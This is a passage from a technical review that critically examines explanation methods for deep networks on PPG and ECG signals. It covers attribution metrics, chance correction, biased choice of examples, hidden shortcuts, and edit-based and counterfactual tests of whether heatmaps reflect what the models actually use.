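In *Explainability Metrics of Deep Convolutional Networks for Photoplethysmography Quality Assessment*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to measure plausibility over a whole test set of intensive-care recordings. They trained two networks to detect whether a 30-second PPG segment contained an artefact. One took the signal as a list of numbers and the other took an image of it. On 2,683 segments from 13 stroke patients, the signal network was 98.9% accurate and the image network 98.5%.

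One experienced annotator marked where each artefact began and ended in the 825 test segments that contained one. The researchers then calculated congruence, the share of attribution inside the marks:

congruence = Σⱼ zⱼ|aⱼ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

Here aⱼ is the score of sample j, and zⱼ is 1 inside a marked artefact and 0 outside it. The measure resembles coverage of a guideline region, but it uses marks specific to each recording and also counts negative scores. The researchers kept negative scores because they expected evidence both for and against an artefact to lie in the irregular part of the signal.

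| Attribution method | Signal network | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 48.3% | 37.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.9% | 38.5% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 60.2% | 32.2% |
| Average | 50.8% | 36.0% |

On average, 50.78% of the signal network's attribution fell inside the marks, compared with 36.03% for the image network. Without Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test on photographs, the average gap shrinks from about 15 percentage points to 8.

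Some of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers converted the image maps. They reduced each column of pixels to its highest score to compare the map with marks along the time axis. In a noisy map, nearly every column contains a fairly high score, so this step would spread attribution along the whole segment.

### What agreement would chance produce?

If attribution were spread evenly over a segment, congruence would equal the share of the segment marked as artefact. Zhang, Ding and colleagues do not report that share, so readers cannot calculate chance congruence from the paper. The table shows congruence after the chance correction used earlier for coverage, for three possible values of that share.

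| Artefact share, if it were | Signal network, corrected | Image network, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 20% |
| 36% | 23% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | −28% |

The same published figures could therefore mean that both networks' attributions clearly favoured the artefacts, or that neither network's did. According to the paper, artefacts were on average much shorter than the clean stretches, which suggests that their share was below half, but the paper doesn't give the number. The comparison between the networks is safer because both had the same segments and so the same chance level.

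The paper's second measure, the AUROC for telling marked samples from unmarked ones by their attribution scores, does have a known chance level, 0.5. Averaged over the three methods, it was 0.69 for the signal network and 0.62 for the image network, so attribution scores tended to be higher on the artefacts. But motion often causes large swings in a PPG, and DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients tend to give large swings high scores. Ranking samples by the size of the swings alone might also have given an AUROC above 0.5, but the researchers did not test this.

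### Agreement and accuracy

The researchers trained 25 more signal networks on between 5% and 50% of the data to see whether networks with higher congruence were also more accurate. The correlation between congruence and accuracy was 0.478, so congruence accounted for about 23% of the variation in accuracy. The p-value was 0.016, above the threshold of 0.008 they had set because they were testing six correlations. More training data could also have improved both without any direct link between them.

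Among the exceptions, some networks with more than 90% accuracy had poor agreement, with their attribution spread evenly or concentrated on clean stretches. Others had good agreement but poor accuracy, which can happen when a badly set constant in the last layer makes a network classify every segment as clean. Congruence therefore cannot replace a measurement of accuracy.

The test set was also easier than recordings from a real ward, because it included only segments on which three labellers agreed. This excluded 317 of the original 3,000 segments, and doubtful segments like these are the ones a clinician would most want explained.

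### A stroke model that hardly needs its waveforms

Newer models often combine waveforms with vital signs, the numbers that the monitor displays. *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from 30 stroke patients to predict a sudden worsening of brain function within 30 minutes. Its network receives short stretches of ECG, breathing and PPG signals each second, along with measurements such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure, and uses 15 seconds of this data at a time.

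The researchers explain the network with an Integrated Gradients figure that colours parts of the waveforms and shows how each vital sign raises or lowers the predicted risk. They say experts can use the figure to check whether the network's evidence agrees with physiology, but they report no such check and no test of faithfulness.

The researchers' own comparison raises doubts about what the coloured waveforms show. The full network had an AUROC of 0.9996, and a version without any waveforms reached 0.9999, so the vital signs alone were enough to rank the windows almost perfectly. The F1 score did fall, from 0.984 to 0.953, which the researchers take as evidence that waveform shape is indispensable. But F1 depends on the alarm threshold, so part of the fall may come from the threshold used. A coloured QRS complex may show that the full network responds to the complex, but it doesn't show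 that the prediction needs it.

The researchers split the data by patient, which prevents direct leakage but leaves only about three patients for testing. With so few, the near-perfect scores could reflect a stable difference between patients who deteriorated and those who did not, such as blood pressure, rather than signs of approaching deterioration. An analyst could check this by comparing windows before deterioration with earlier, stable windows from the same patient.

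### Attribution that rises with a vital sign

Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, predict whether a critically ill child will deteriorate in the next 15 minutes of a transfer between hospitals. Their models use vital signs recorded once a second and clinical information such as the diagnosis, but no waveforms. On 155 test transports, the AUROC was 0.851 for respiratory deterioration and 0.792 for cardiovascular.

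Kapur and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to rank the inputs over the test set and to explain individual predictions. They plotted the attribution for a two-year-old against the child's vital signs. The attribution surged when oxygen saturation fell below 94%, and surged three more times, each coinciding with a rise in blood pressure. They conclude that the model's logic is well synchronised with clinical thresholds.

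However, the formula produces such surges almost automatically. The researchers rescale oxygen saturation as (saturation − 97)/6, so 97% becomes 0 and 91% becomes −1. Suppose the reference input is 0 and the average slope of the output is −0.5. The attribution is then 0 at a saturation of 97%, 0.25 at 94% and 0.5 at 91%. It rises because saturation has moved away from the reference, and it would rise in almost any model whose output depends on saturation.

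A model with a slope of −0.05 would hardly react to low oxygen, but the surge in its scores would look the same on a plot scaled to its highest score. If the plot shows only the size of the scores, a model that lowers its risk estimate when oxygen is low would produce the same surge. A loose finger sensor can also lower the reading, and the plot cannot show whether the model would respond differently to a real fall in oxygen.

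Agreement is even less surprising given how the researchers defined deterioration. An automatic rule labelled respiratory deterioration partly by low oxygen saturation, which was also one of the model's inputs. Kapur and colleagues argue that the model cannot simply rediscover this rule, because it receives only data from before the 15 minutes it predicts. This rules out direct copying, but a child whose saturation is low now is more likely to have low saturation soon, and the model also receives earlier deteriorations flagged by the same rule. We would therefore expect attribution on saturation from a model that mainly predicts that recent problems will continue.

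Editing the inputs would be a stronger test. The analyst could lower the saturation for one minute and leave everything else unchanged, as a loose sensor might, then repeat the edit and add the changes in breathing and heart rate that accompany a real event. If the output rises equally in both cases, the model is not using the other signs to recognise a false reading. The analyst should also count, over all the test transports, how often attribution surges without a change in a vital sign and how often a vital sign changes without a surge.

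### Traces of treatment

A vital sign can reflect a doctor's decision as well as the patient's physiology. Of the transported children, 64% had no arterial pressure readings, mostly because they had no arterial line. Kapur and colleagues deliberately gave the model a mask that distinguishes measured from missing values. They found that having arterial readings was associated with positive predictions, probably because doctors insert arterial lines in less stable children.

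High attribution for "arterial pressure" could therefore mean that the pressure was abnormal or merely that someone had inserted an arterial line. In a hospital that uses these lines more freely, the model might overestimate the risk. Analysts should report separate attribution scores for the mask and the pressure.

Treatment can also change the label. Michard and colleagues point out that if doctors respond to a warning of low blood pressure and prevent it, the correct warning counts as a false alarm. Similarly, if doctors in the training data usually treat a certain pattern of falling pressure in time, a network may associate the pattern with low risk. A faithful attribution would then show falling pressure lowering the predicted risk, which a clinician might mistake for a fault in the attribution method.

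### A waveform index that followed one number

The Hypotension Prediction Index shows why describing a model's inputs is not enough. This commercial warning system for surgical and critically ill patients forecasts a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* explains that the index combines 23 features of the arterial waveform, selected from more than 2.6 million, which suggests that it detects subtle changes in the shape of the pulse.

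But Michard and colleagues report that in 100 surgical patients, the index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the current mean pressure. They attribute this to how the developers selected the training data, which made current pressure a very strong predictor.

*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compared the index with a plain pressure alarm in 91 surgical patients. Hypotension followed 30.6% of the index's immediate alerts, with an average warning time of 2.4 minutes, and 27.3% of alerts from a pressure alarm set at 72 mmHg, with an average of 2.2 minutes. When the index had to stay high for 40 seconds before alerting, hypotension followed 55.6% of its alerts, but applying the same delay to the pressure alarm largely removed the difference.

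A heatmap of the arterial waveform might have highlighted the upstroke or the peak of each pulse without revealing that the model relied mostly on mean pressure. To test for this, the analyst can add 5 mmHg to every sample, which changes the mean but not the shape, and then alter the shape while keeping the mean fixed. If only the first edit changes the output, the model relies mostly on the mean. Comparing the model with a one-variable alarm is even simpler and needs no access to the model's internals.

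### Explanations of alarm and sepsis models

Few published alarm or sepsis models that use waveforms have had their attributions tested. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from their alarm network with those from a simpler version. They measured how concentrated the maps were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when attribution is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it is concentrated in a few places. The average was 0.52 for the simpler version and 0.65 for their network, whose maps were more concentrated in 89.1% of cases.

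This measures how concentrated a map is, so a map concentrated on the wrong second would also score well. The researchers included only true alarms, 128 in total, because these contain a real onset of tachycardia to compare with. But the network is meant to reject false alarms, which make up about 71% of the collection, and the researchers show a map for only one of them.

In that example, the map highlights a movement artefact, and the researchers conclude that the network recognised it as noise. Grad-CAM highlights whatever raises the output it explains, but the paper does not state which output that was. If it was the score for a true alarm, the artefact counted as evidence for tachycardia. A Grad-CAM map also cannot show whether the network relied on the ECG, the PPG or the arterial pressure.

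For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, explanations more often concern hourly chart data, as in Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026), *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*. *Cardiovascular and Autonomic Phenotypes Reveal Distinct Mechanisms of Sepsis Decompensation* instead derives 192 measures from the ECG, PPG and breathing signals of 2,174 patients. However, its explanations describe four groups of patients and do not explain a warning for an individual.

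Models that use derived measures are also vulnerable to errors in calculating those measures. The review *Transforming sepsis management* lists heart-rate variability among the most useful waveform features and notes that calculating it requires artefact removal and peak detection. Suppose a patient has ten RR intervals of exactly 800 ms, so RMSSD is zero. If motion creates one false peak that splits an interval into 300 and 500 ms, RMSSD rises to 195 ms. An explanation method would then correctly attribute the higher predicted risk to heart-rate variability, although the patient's heart rate had not varied.

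### How choosing examples weakens a claim

He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, trained a general-purpose PPG network on emergency-department recordings paired with patients' medical records. They display its attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the signal, and report that these are consistently higher on the rising part of the pulse and the region between peaks. They conclude that the network focuses on clinically meaningful parts rather than stretches dominated by noise.

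However, the paper uses "several low-noise examples for clearer visualization", and recordings with hardly any noise cannot be used to test whether the network ignores it. The paper also reports the signal quality of all the test segments for atrial fibrillation, which shows how much this choice left out. It gives the average weight that the network places on its pretrained features, as opposed to the local shape of the pulse.

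| Signal quality | Test segments | Share | Weight on pretrained features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100% | 16,226 | 43% | 0.43 |
| 70 to 90% | 10,729 | 28% | 0.51 |
| 50 to 70% | 7,218 | 19% | 0.53 |
| Below 50% | 3,974 | 10% | 0.61 |

More than half the segments fall below the top quality band. The network relies less on the shape of the pulse as quality falls, so attention maps from clean segments are a poor guide to how it processes the rest.

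Selection can take other forms. Kapur and colleagues illustrate individual explanations with two correct predictions, although only about 13% of their model's respiratory alerts were correct. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-based deep learning model for real-time prediction of intraoperative hypotension*, trained a model on 319,699 operations but explored its interpretability in only ten, which they called "representative". *Pediatric Electrocardiogram-Based Deep Learning to Predict Secundum Atrial Septal Defects* averages its saliency maps, but only over the 100 ECGs with the highest predictions, so the average shows little about borderline or missed cases. By contrast, *Deep learning algorithm for detection of acute heart failure* shows a false alarm and a missed case alongside two correct outputs.

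### Drawing a fair sample

A fair sample needs rules that the analyst fixes before seeing any maps:

1. Choose one segment at random from each patient. The *VTaC* alarms come from only 2,260 recordings, about 2.2 alarms each, and alarms from one recording share a patient and a monitor. Where the data do not identify patients, choose one segment per recording.
2. Sort the segments into correct alarms, false alarms, missed events and correct silences, and draw the same number at random from each. If there are few missed events, include them all.
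3. Measure signal quality without using the network, and make sure that each group includes noisy segments and segments with missing channels.
4. Check that every monitor type and every ward is represented, and draw more cases where necessary. Monitors filter signals differently, and wards differ in their patients and treatments.
5. Compute every map with the same method and settings, and publish the results for all of them, including any that look wrong.

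If ten randomly chosen maps all look plausible, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (upper 95% confidence limit). If sixty maps all look plausible, that limit falls to about 5%. These limits apply separately to each monitor type and ward, so ten cases from a children's unit give little information about that unit, even if the whole sample is large.

Because the sample deliberately includes extra errors and noisy segments, the analyst must weight the results by how common each group is. Suppose that maps look plausible in 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of segments in the four quality bands above, from cleanest to noisiest. A simple average gives 65%, while weighting by the number of segments gives 75%. Using only the cleanest band would give 90%. The analyst should also report the four separate figures, since a nurse looking at a noisy trace needs to know that maps look plausible in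 only 30% of the noisiest segments.

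## When an attribution and physiology disagree

Suppose a network predicts heart failure, and its heatmaps keep highlighting the end of the QRS complex, where cardiologists know of no sign of heart failure. The network may be using a shortcut, such as a difference between two hospitals' machines. The attribution method may be highlighting the wrong part of the signal, while the network relies on something else. Or the network may have found a real sign that cardiologists have not described.

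The same heatmap can result from a shortcut in the network, a fault in the attribution method, or a real physiological sign, so only further tests can identify the cause. An analyst who finds a shortcut should not use the network on patients, and one who finds a fault in the attribution method should replace the method. A real sign may lead to a discovery.

Rereading the ECG is a good first step before running any tests, because the label may be wrong. In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) describe a recording labelled normal in which their network detected ST and T-wave changes. When they reviewed the recording, they found abnormal Q waves and flattened T waves, which suggest an old infarction, so the label was wrong.

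### An order of tests

The table lists five tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, with the result to expect under each cause.

| Test | The network uses a shortcut | The method misreports the network | The sign is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an unrelated attribution method | Same region | Often a different region | Same region |
| Retrain from other random starts | Usually the same region | Region may change | Usually the same region |
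| Edit the suspected feature | Output changes | Output hardly changes | Output changes |
| Test at another hospital | Feature stops predicting the condition | Does not apply | Feature still predicts it |
| Look for a mechanism | Leads to equipment or treatment | Does not apply | Leads to the heart |

Changing the attribution method or retraining the network can raise or lower suspicion about a map but can't settle whether it is right, since equally accurate networks in Utrecht often had different maps for the same ECG. A shortcut usually still appears in the map after both changes because it is in the training data, so a stable map is not evidence of a new physiological finding. Editing the feature in the signal is the most direct way to test whether the map misrepresents what the network uses.

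Testing the classifier at another hospital helps only if the suspected shortcut is absent or different there. Two hospitals that use the same brand of ECG machine, for example, may apply the same filters to the signal. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a network that loses one feature can still do well with the others. The analyst should measure the feature at the second hospital and check whether it still predicts the condition. If it predicts less well, that doesn't prove it was a shortcut, because a real physiological sign may also predict less well when the patients are different.

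The search for a mechanism comes last because people can think of one for almost any part of the heartbeat. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review of networks that predict atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm, reports that heatmaps highlight the end of the P wave, when the left atrium depolarizes. Scarring in the left atrium can precede fibrillation. This is a good explanation, but if the heatmaps had highlighted the PR interval instead, slow conduction could have explained that equally well. A mechanism is stronger evidence if it predicts something researchers can check separately, such as scarring on a heart scan.

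### Predicting sex from the ECG

Cardiologists can hardly ever tell a person's sex from an ECG, although women have, on average, a shorter QRS complex, a longer QT interval and a faster heart rate. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from the median beats of about 9,000 Danish adults. It was right for 89% of 6,667 people in a second Danish study. Maps from a modified Grad-CAM highlighted the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave, where the trace falls from its peak. The researchers concluded that the downslope is crucial and offers new insight into how men's and women's hearts differ.

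Grad-CAM can hardly support such a precise claim about this network. The network's main part has 16 convolutional layers, each with filters 50 positions wide, so a single output can depend on up to 16 × 49 + 1 = 785 positions, more than the 600 samples in the beat. A high score above the downslope could therefore reflect information from the T wave.

The researchers also replaced each wave in turn with a straight line and measured the accuracy again.

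| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole beat | 88.8% |
| P wave removed | 87.5% |
| T wave removed | 79.8% |
| QRS complex removed | 62.4% |

Women made up 51.2% of the test group, so always answering "female" would be 51.2% accurate. The network's accuracy was 38 percentage points higher, and removing the QRS complex lowered it by 26 points. That is good evidence that the QRS complex matters, but not that the downslope in particular does. Removing the T wave lowered accuracy by nine points, which Hicks and colleagues call a minor influence, though it is almost a quarter of the 38-point gain.

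Their last check was a logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum of measurements. With QRS duration alone, it was 69% accurate. Adding the heights and timing of the R and S waves (the S wave is the dip after the R-peak) raised this to 73%. The researchers see this as confirmation, because slopes can be inferred from heights and times. But a slope is a height divided by a time, and a weighted sum cannot divide one measurement by another. The regression also added several measurements at once, so we cannot attribute the four-point gain to the downslope, and it is still 16 points less accurate than the network.

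The downslope may also partly reflect the known difference in QRS duration. If an R wave falls by 1.4 mV in 40 ms, its slope is 35 mV per second. If the whole QRS complex is 10% shorter, the same fall takes 36 ms and the slope is about 39 mV per second.

In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) tried to find the same feature in other data. They adapted an existing network to predict sex, using 5,000 ten-second recordings from PTB-XL, and explained it with Grad-CAM. Two doctors with experience in general practice, internal medicine and diabetes care examined the maps. Without knowing the patients' sex, the doctors looked closely at 15 normal ECGs that the network had classified with the most certainty.

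Neither doctor could find a feature that the maps consistently marked. Most maps did not mark the same part of each QRS complex, and the doctors trusted the network less after seeing them.

Of the maps from women, 93% were also almost entirely dark blue, the colour for low importance, compared with 60% of those from men. The doctors suggested that the network had learned male patterns and output "female" when they were absent. Grad-CAM could also produce this difference by itself. It discards evidence that lowers the explained output, so if that output rises for men, it discards all the evidence for "female".

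These results do not refute the earlier claim, because the 2023 network was right only 74% of the time and its maps were too coarse to test the downslope. Its last convolutional layer had five positions for ten seconds of signal, so each position covered two seconds. The researchers used the layer before it to get more detail, but marking a 30 ms downslope would take more than 300 positions.

The role of the QRS complex is therefore well supported, but that of the downslope remains a hypothesis. A direct test would make the downslope steeper without changing the height of the R wave or the duration of the QRS complex. If several retrained networks then changed their outputs in the same direction, the hypothesis would be much stronger.

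### What makes an ECG look old

Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, trained a network to estimate age from the ECGs of more than 1.5 million Brazilian patients. Its estimates were off by 8.4 years on average, but the errors predicted mortality. After adjustment for age and sex, people whose ECG-age was more than eight years above their real age died at 1.79 times the rate of those with a smaller gap. Among people with normal ECGs, the ratio was still 1.53.

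To see whether doctors could recognise what the network responded to, the researchers made 134 pairs of ECGs. Both people in a pair were the same age, but one had an ECG-age more than eight years above their real age and the other more than eight years below it. Three doctors chose the older-looking ECG in each pair, and the majority choice counted as their answer.

The doctors did not choose significantly better than chance. They were right 64% of the time before receiving feedback, 62% while receiving it and 45% afterwards. These percentages imply about 77 correct answers out of 134, or 57%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be between about 49% and 66%, so the doctors may have had a slight ability that the test was too small to detect.

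The same doctors then looked at 50 pairs of normal ECGs with saliency maps and reported that the maps highlighted the P and T waves more than expected. Lima and colleagues also computed attributions by frequency, and components between 8 and 15 Hz contributed most. They suggest that the network relies on low frequencies, which are usually associated with P and T waves.

The two maps agree less than this suggests. A wave that lasts d seconds resembles half a cycle of an oscillation at 1/(2d) Hz, which gives 2.5 Hz for a 200 ms T wave, 5 Hz for a 100 ms P wave and 12.5 Hz for a 40 ms R wave. Real waves contain a range of frequencies, but 8 to 15 Hz fits the QRS complex better than the T wave. Removing these frequencies from one wave at a time would show which wave the network depends on.

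*Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk* (Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) applied the same network to a German population study with follow-up of up to 21 years. The network again explained about 70% of the variation in age, and people with a high ECG-age again died at a higher rate, by a factor of 1.41. These results make it unlikely that the network relies on a shortcut specific to the Brazilian clinics.

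The researchers averaged Integrated Gradients scores over all heartbeats and found that every part of the beat influenced the estimated age. In lead V1, the P wave raised the estimate. The 30 ms on either side of the R-peak lowered it, and the next 60 ms raised it. In V4, the R-peak and T wave raised it. The researchers conclude that the network is consistent with clinical knowledge, but this is weak evidence, because a map that marks every wave will include almost any wave that clinicians consider important.

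The scores may change sign within the QRS complex in V1 because the voltage does. This lead usually has a small upward R wave followed by a deep downward S wave. If the average slope is negative throughout the complex, multiplying it by the voltage gives negative scores on the R wave and positive scores on the S wave. In that case, a lower voltage would raise the network's age estimate in both waves.

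Women made up 40% of the people whose age the network overestimated and 66% of those whose age it underestimated, so comparing the two groups' maps mixes signs of ageing with differences between men and women. Computing the maps separately for each sex would remove this problem.

Hempel and colleagues also compared the groups on four standard measurements known to change with age, including P-wave duration and the PR interval. All four differed significantly, but the groups overlapped so much that these measurements could not explain the network's output. Four years after the first study, the network's estimates have held up in another country, but nobody has identified the features that produce them.

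### Shortcuts that a heatmap can and cannot expose

A heatmap can expose a shortcut that is in a different part of the input from the relevant evidence. Hicks and colleagues cite a chest X-ray network that relied on labels in the images that revealed the referring department, and failed on images without them. A faithful map would have highlighted the labels, making the mistake easy to see.

Many shortcuts in heart signals have no separate location that an attribution map could highlight. The software that produced the Danish median beats puts each wave at nearly the same position in every recording. A network could estimate the end of the T wave by reading the voltage at a fixed position, and its map would mark the end of the T wave, as a cardiologist would hope. To prevent this, the researchers randomly shifted each beat by up to 40 ms in either direction during training, so that the network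 had to find the waves.

Heart rate can also act as a shortcut when the input contains only a single beat. The same study trained a network to estimate heart rate from the median beat, and its average error was 1.6 beats per minute, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the average heart rate. Sick patients often have fast heartbeats, so a network meant to detect a disease from the shape of the beat might partly be detecting a fast heart rate. Its heatmap would still mark ordinary waves, but comparing patients with healthy people who have the same heart rate would reveal the problem.

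Flat recordings are another example. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) found 821 nearly flat recordings among the normal ECGs in a public Brazilian collection. Detached or faulty sensors probably caused them. A network trained on such data can learn that a flat line is normal. An attribution that multiplies by the voltage would give the flat stretch a score of zero, so the map would not show the shortcut. The researchers noticed these recordings because their method builds its explanations from pieces of the training data, and some of those pieces were flat.

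The table gives the pattern to expect from some other possible shortcuts, and a more direct check for each.

| Possible shortcut | What a faithful heatmap would mark | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker pulses | A narrow spike before the P wave or QRS complex, which Grad-CAM would blur into the wave | Remove the spikes and run the network again |
| Filter settings | Steep parts of the QRS complex, which look plausible | Apply both hospitals' filters to the same recordings |
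| Electrical hum | Level stretches, or the whole recording | Remove the hum, or compute attributions by frequency |
| Differences between hospitals' patients | Ordinary waves | Compare similar patients within each hospital |

An analyst can also train a second network to predict the hospital or the machine from the signal. If it succeeds, the signal contains the information needed for a shortcut, although the medical network may not use it.

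Checks on signal quality need a sensible definition of noise. Hempel and colleagues found no correlation between the noise in a recording and the estimated age. But they counted only frequencies from 0.66 to 2.5 Hz as signal, so most of the QRS complex counted as noise. Their result is therefore weak evidence on whether hum or muscle noise affects the network.

### What a highlighted T wave leaves open

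Even a perfectly faithful heatmap doesn't show which property of a wave mattered to the classifier. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T wave could mean the classifier used the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval. All three affect the voltages of the same samples.

A sample halfway up a T wave 0.3 mV high might have a voltage of 0.15 mV, rising by 3 mV per second. The voltage at that sample would fall to 0.12 mV if the wave shrank by a fifth, or if it kept its height but arrived 10 ms later. The sample's attribution score therefore cannot distinguish a change in height from a change in an interval.

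Editing the whole wave can separate them. The analyst can:

- multiply the T wave by 0.8, which changes its height but not its timing
- lengthen the ST segment by 10 ms, which delays the T wave without changing its height or shape
- move the peak earlier while keeping its height and the end of the wave fixed, which changes only the shape

If only the delay changes the output, the network is using the interval.

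Heatmaps also do not show whether features matter in combination. ST elevation in V2 and V3 can be harmless, but it suggests ischaemia if other leads show ST depression or if there are new Q waves. A heatmap can highlight all these features without showing that the network's output depends on the combination.

Arends and colleagues propose six levels of explanation to describe how much each kind tells the reader.

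| Level | What the explanation adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No explanation | Only the output | Atrial fibrillation, 97% |
| 1. Localisation | Where the network found something important | Colour over the P wave in V1 |
| 2. Feature modulation | How a change in the ECG alters the output | Shortening the PR interval makes the network more certain of sinus rhythm |
| 3. Named features | A clinical name for the feature | ST elevation in V2 |
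| 4. Causal reasoning | Why the feature supports the diagnosis | ST elevation in the lower leads, with opposite changes elsewhere, suggests infarction |
| 5. Expert-level explanation | The patient's history, published evidence and likely course | Ischaemia is likely given the ECG and earlier illness, and Q waves may follow without treatment |

Heatmaps are at level 1. The scale helps show what is missing from an explanation, but a higher-level explanation is not necessarily more faithful. A program could attach a convincing level 5 paragraph to every infarction that a network detects, even if the network relied on electrical hum.

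### Counterfactual ECGs

A counterfactual reaches level 2 by changing the signal until the output changes. *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024) uses a generative network trained to produce realistic ECGs. For each recording, the generative network makes one version that raises the output of the network being explained and one that lowers it.

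They first tried this on six networks that each estimate one known quantity, such as T wave height, the PR interval or the variation in RR intervals. The generated ECGs changed as expected each time. They then explained a network that estimates blood potassium. Its saliency map marked the T wave but gave no further detail. The counterfactual for high potassium had a taller T wave, a longer PR interval and a wider QRS complex, all textbook signs. For atrial fibrillation, the saliency map marked only the P wave, while in the counterfactual the P wave disappeared and the rhythm became irregular.

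A generator that alters ECGs to explain a network's output can mislead because it has learned which features occur together. High potassium tends to make the T wave taller and the QRS complex wider in the same patients. When the generator makes the T wave taller, it may also widen the QRS complex, even if the network ignores QRS width. The explanation would then fit known physiology but wrongly suggest that the network uses QRS width. To check, the analyst can apply each change separately to the original ECG and measure how much the network's output changes.

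*UniCoMTE* does not use a generator. For an ECG that the network classifies as abnormal, it finds similar normal recordings in the training data. It then looks for the smallest set of segments, each a stretch of one lead, that changes the output to normal when copied from one of those recordings into the ECG. On average, 2.93 segments were enough.

Li and colleagues also tested whether one explanation applied to other patients. They took a normal ECG that the network had misclassified, found the segments that corrected the error, and copied them into other normal ECGs with the same error. This corrected between 43% and 58% of them, depending on the mistaken diagnosis, although the group misclassified as atrial fibrillation had only eight cases. The result needs a control that copies randomly chosen segments, because any segment from a clearly normal ECG might push a borderline case towards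 normal.

Cardiology clinicians found most of the explanations helpful, but four examples misled more than half of them. One contained flat stretches. In another, copying segments removed the left bundle branch block but introduced an atrioventricular block. The other two were meant to turn an abnormally slow heartbeat into a normal one, but the heart rate stayed at about 50 beats per minute.

The slow-heartbeat examples may be more useful than the clinicians' ratings suggest. The network's output changed to "normal" even though the heart was still beating too slowly. If the copied segments were otherwise realistic, the network does not reliably use heart rate to detect a slow heartbeat. The clinicians judged whether the change made medical sense, but a faithful explanation of a flawed network often won't make medical sense.

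Copying segments can also produce impossible ECGs, because replacing a stretch of lead II alone breaks its fixed relation to leads I and III. Replacing the same stretch in all the limb leads would avoid this.

### Explanations built from concepts

Concept-based methods describe a network's output using features that people can name, rather than separate samples. Boubekki and colleagues represent the activity of a trained network's later layers at each moment of the ECG as a list of numbers. They group these lists into 20 clusters of similar activity, then colour each stretch of the ECG by its cluster.

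The clusters matched parts of the heartbeat that nobody had taught the network to separate. One covered the start of the T wave, another its peak and a third its end. To test whether the clusters captured what the network uses, the researchers trained a simple classifier using only the proportion of each recording that fell into each cluster. Its outputs matched the network's 93% of the time, compared with 79% for a similar classifier trained on the raw signal.

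This is better evidence than a resemblance to textbook waves, but the shares leave out the order of the clusters, so they cannot represent a rhythm directly. A person also has to name each cluster by looking at where it appears, and this is again ambiguous for the T wave, because a cluster at its peak could stand for the wave's height or its shape.

Another approach is to base the network's predictions on nameable features from the start. A variational autoencoder compresses each ECG into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the ECG from them. Changing one number and reconstructing the ECG shows what that number represents, such as QRS width. A simple formula can then make the prediction from these numbers, and its weights explain the prediction. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on more than three million ECGs in *A Novel Variational Autoencoder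 Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*.

One number may still combine several features, and the compression can discard important details. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models (2025)* compares models with different degrees of explainability and finds that the interpretable ones perform worse.

*Advanced electrocardiography heart age* estimates the heart's age from ECG measurements alone. Among 731 patients, those whose heart age was at least ten years above their actual age had about twice the rate of death or admission for heart failure. But its C-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. People can inspect every step of such a model, which makes shortcuts easier to find, but the model can only use signs that someone has already thought to measure.

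### Following a discovery claim to the end

In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) did much more than produce a heatmap. They linked ECGs from a Swedish region to death certificates and trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. The network's AUROC was 0.872 on patients whose data they had set aside until the journal provisionally accepted the paper.

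The researchers then used a generative network to gradually change a low-risk heartbeat into a high-risk one. Some of the changes were known signs of heart disease, but one was new, as far as they know. In lead aVL, the sharp dip after the R wave disappeared and the R wave ended in a slow, slurred descent. A saliency map also marked this region, but the researchers said it gave no further clues.

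Next they turned the shape into a measurement. From the R-peak to the end of the QRS complex, they averaged the size of the change in voltage from each sample to the next:

average change = (1/n) × Σ |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|

If this stretch lasts 50 ms, it contains 25 steps at 500 samples a second. A wave that falls from 1.0 mV to −0.3 mV and returns to zero changes by 1.6 mV in total, or 0.064 mV per step. A slurred wave that falls from 1.0 mV straight to zero changes by an average of 0.040 mV per step. They also measured how abruptly the slope changes.

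Low values of these measurements predicted sudden death in Sweden and dangerous heart rhythms in a San Diego health system, after adjustment for standard ECG measurements. In a smaller Taiwanese group, the relationship was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

The San Diego results also make one possible shortcut less likely. A machine that filters out more high frequencies smooths the QRS complex, which lowers both measurements. If the sickest Swedish patients had their ECGs taken on such machines, the marker would reflect the equipment. The same shortcut would work in San Diego only if filter settings were also related to risk there.

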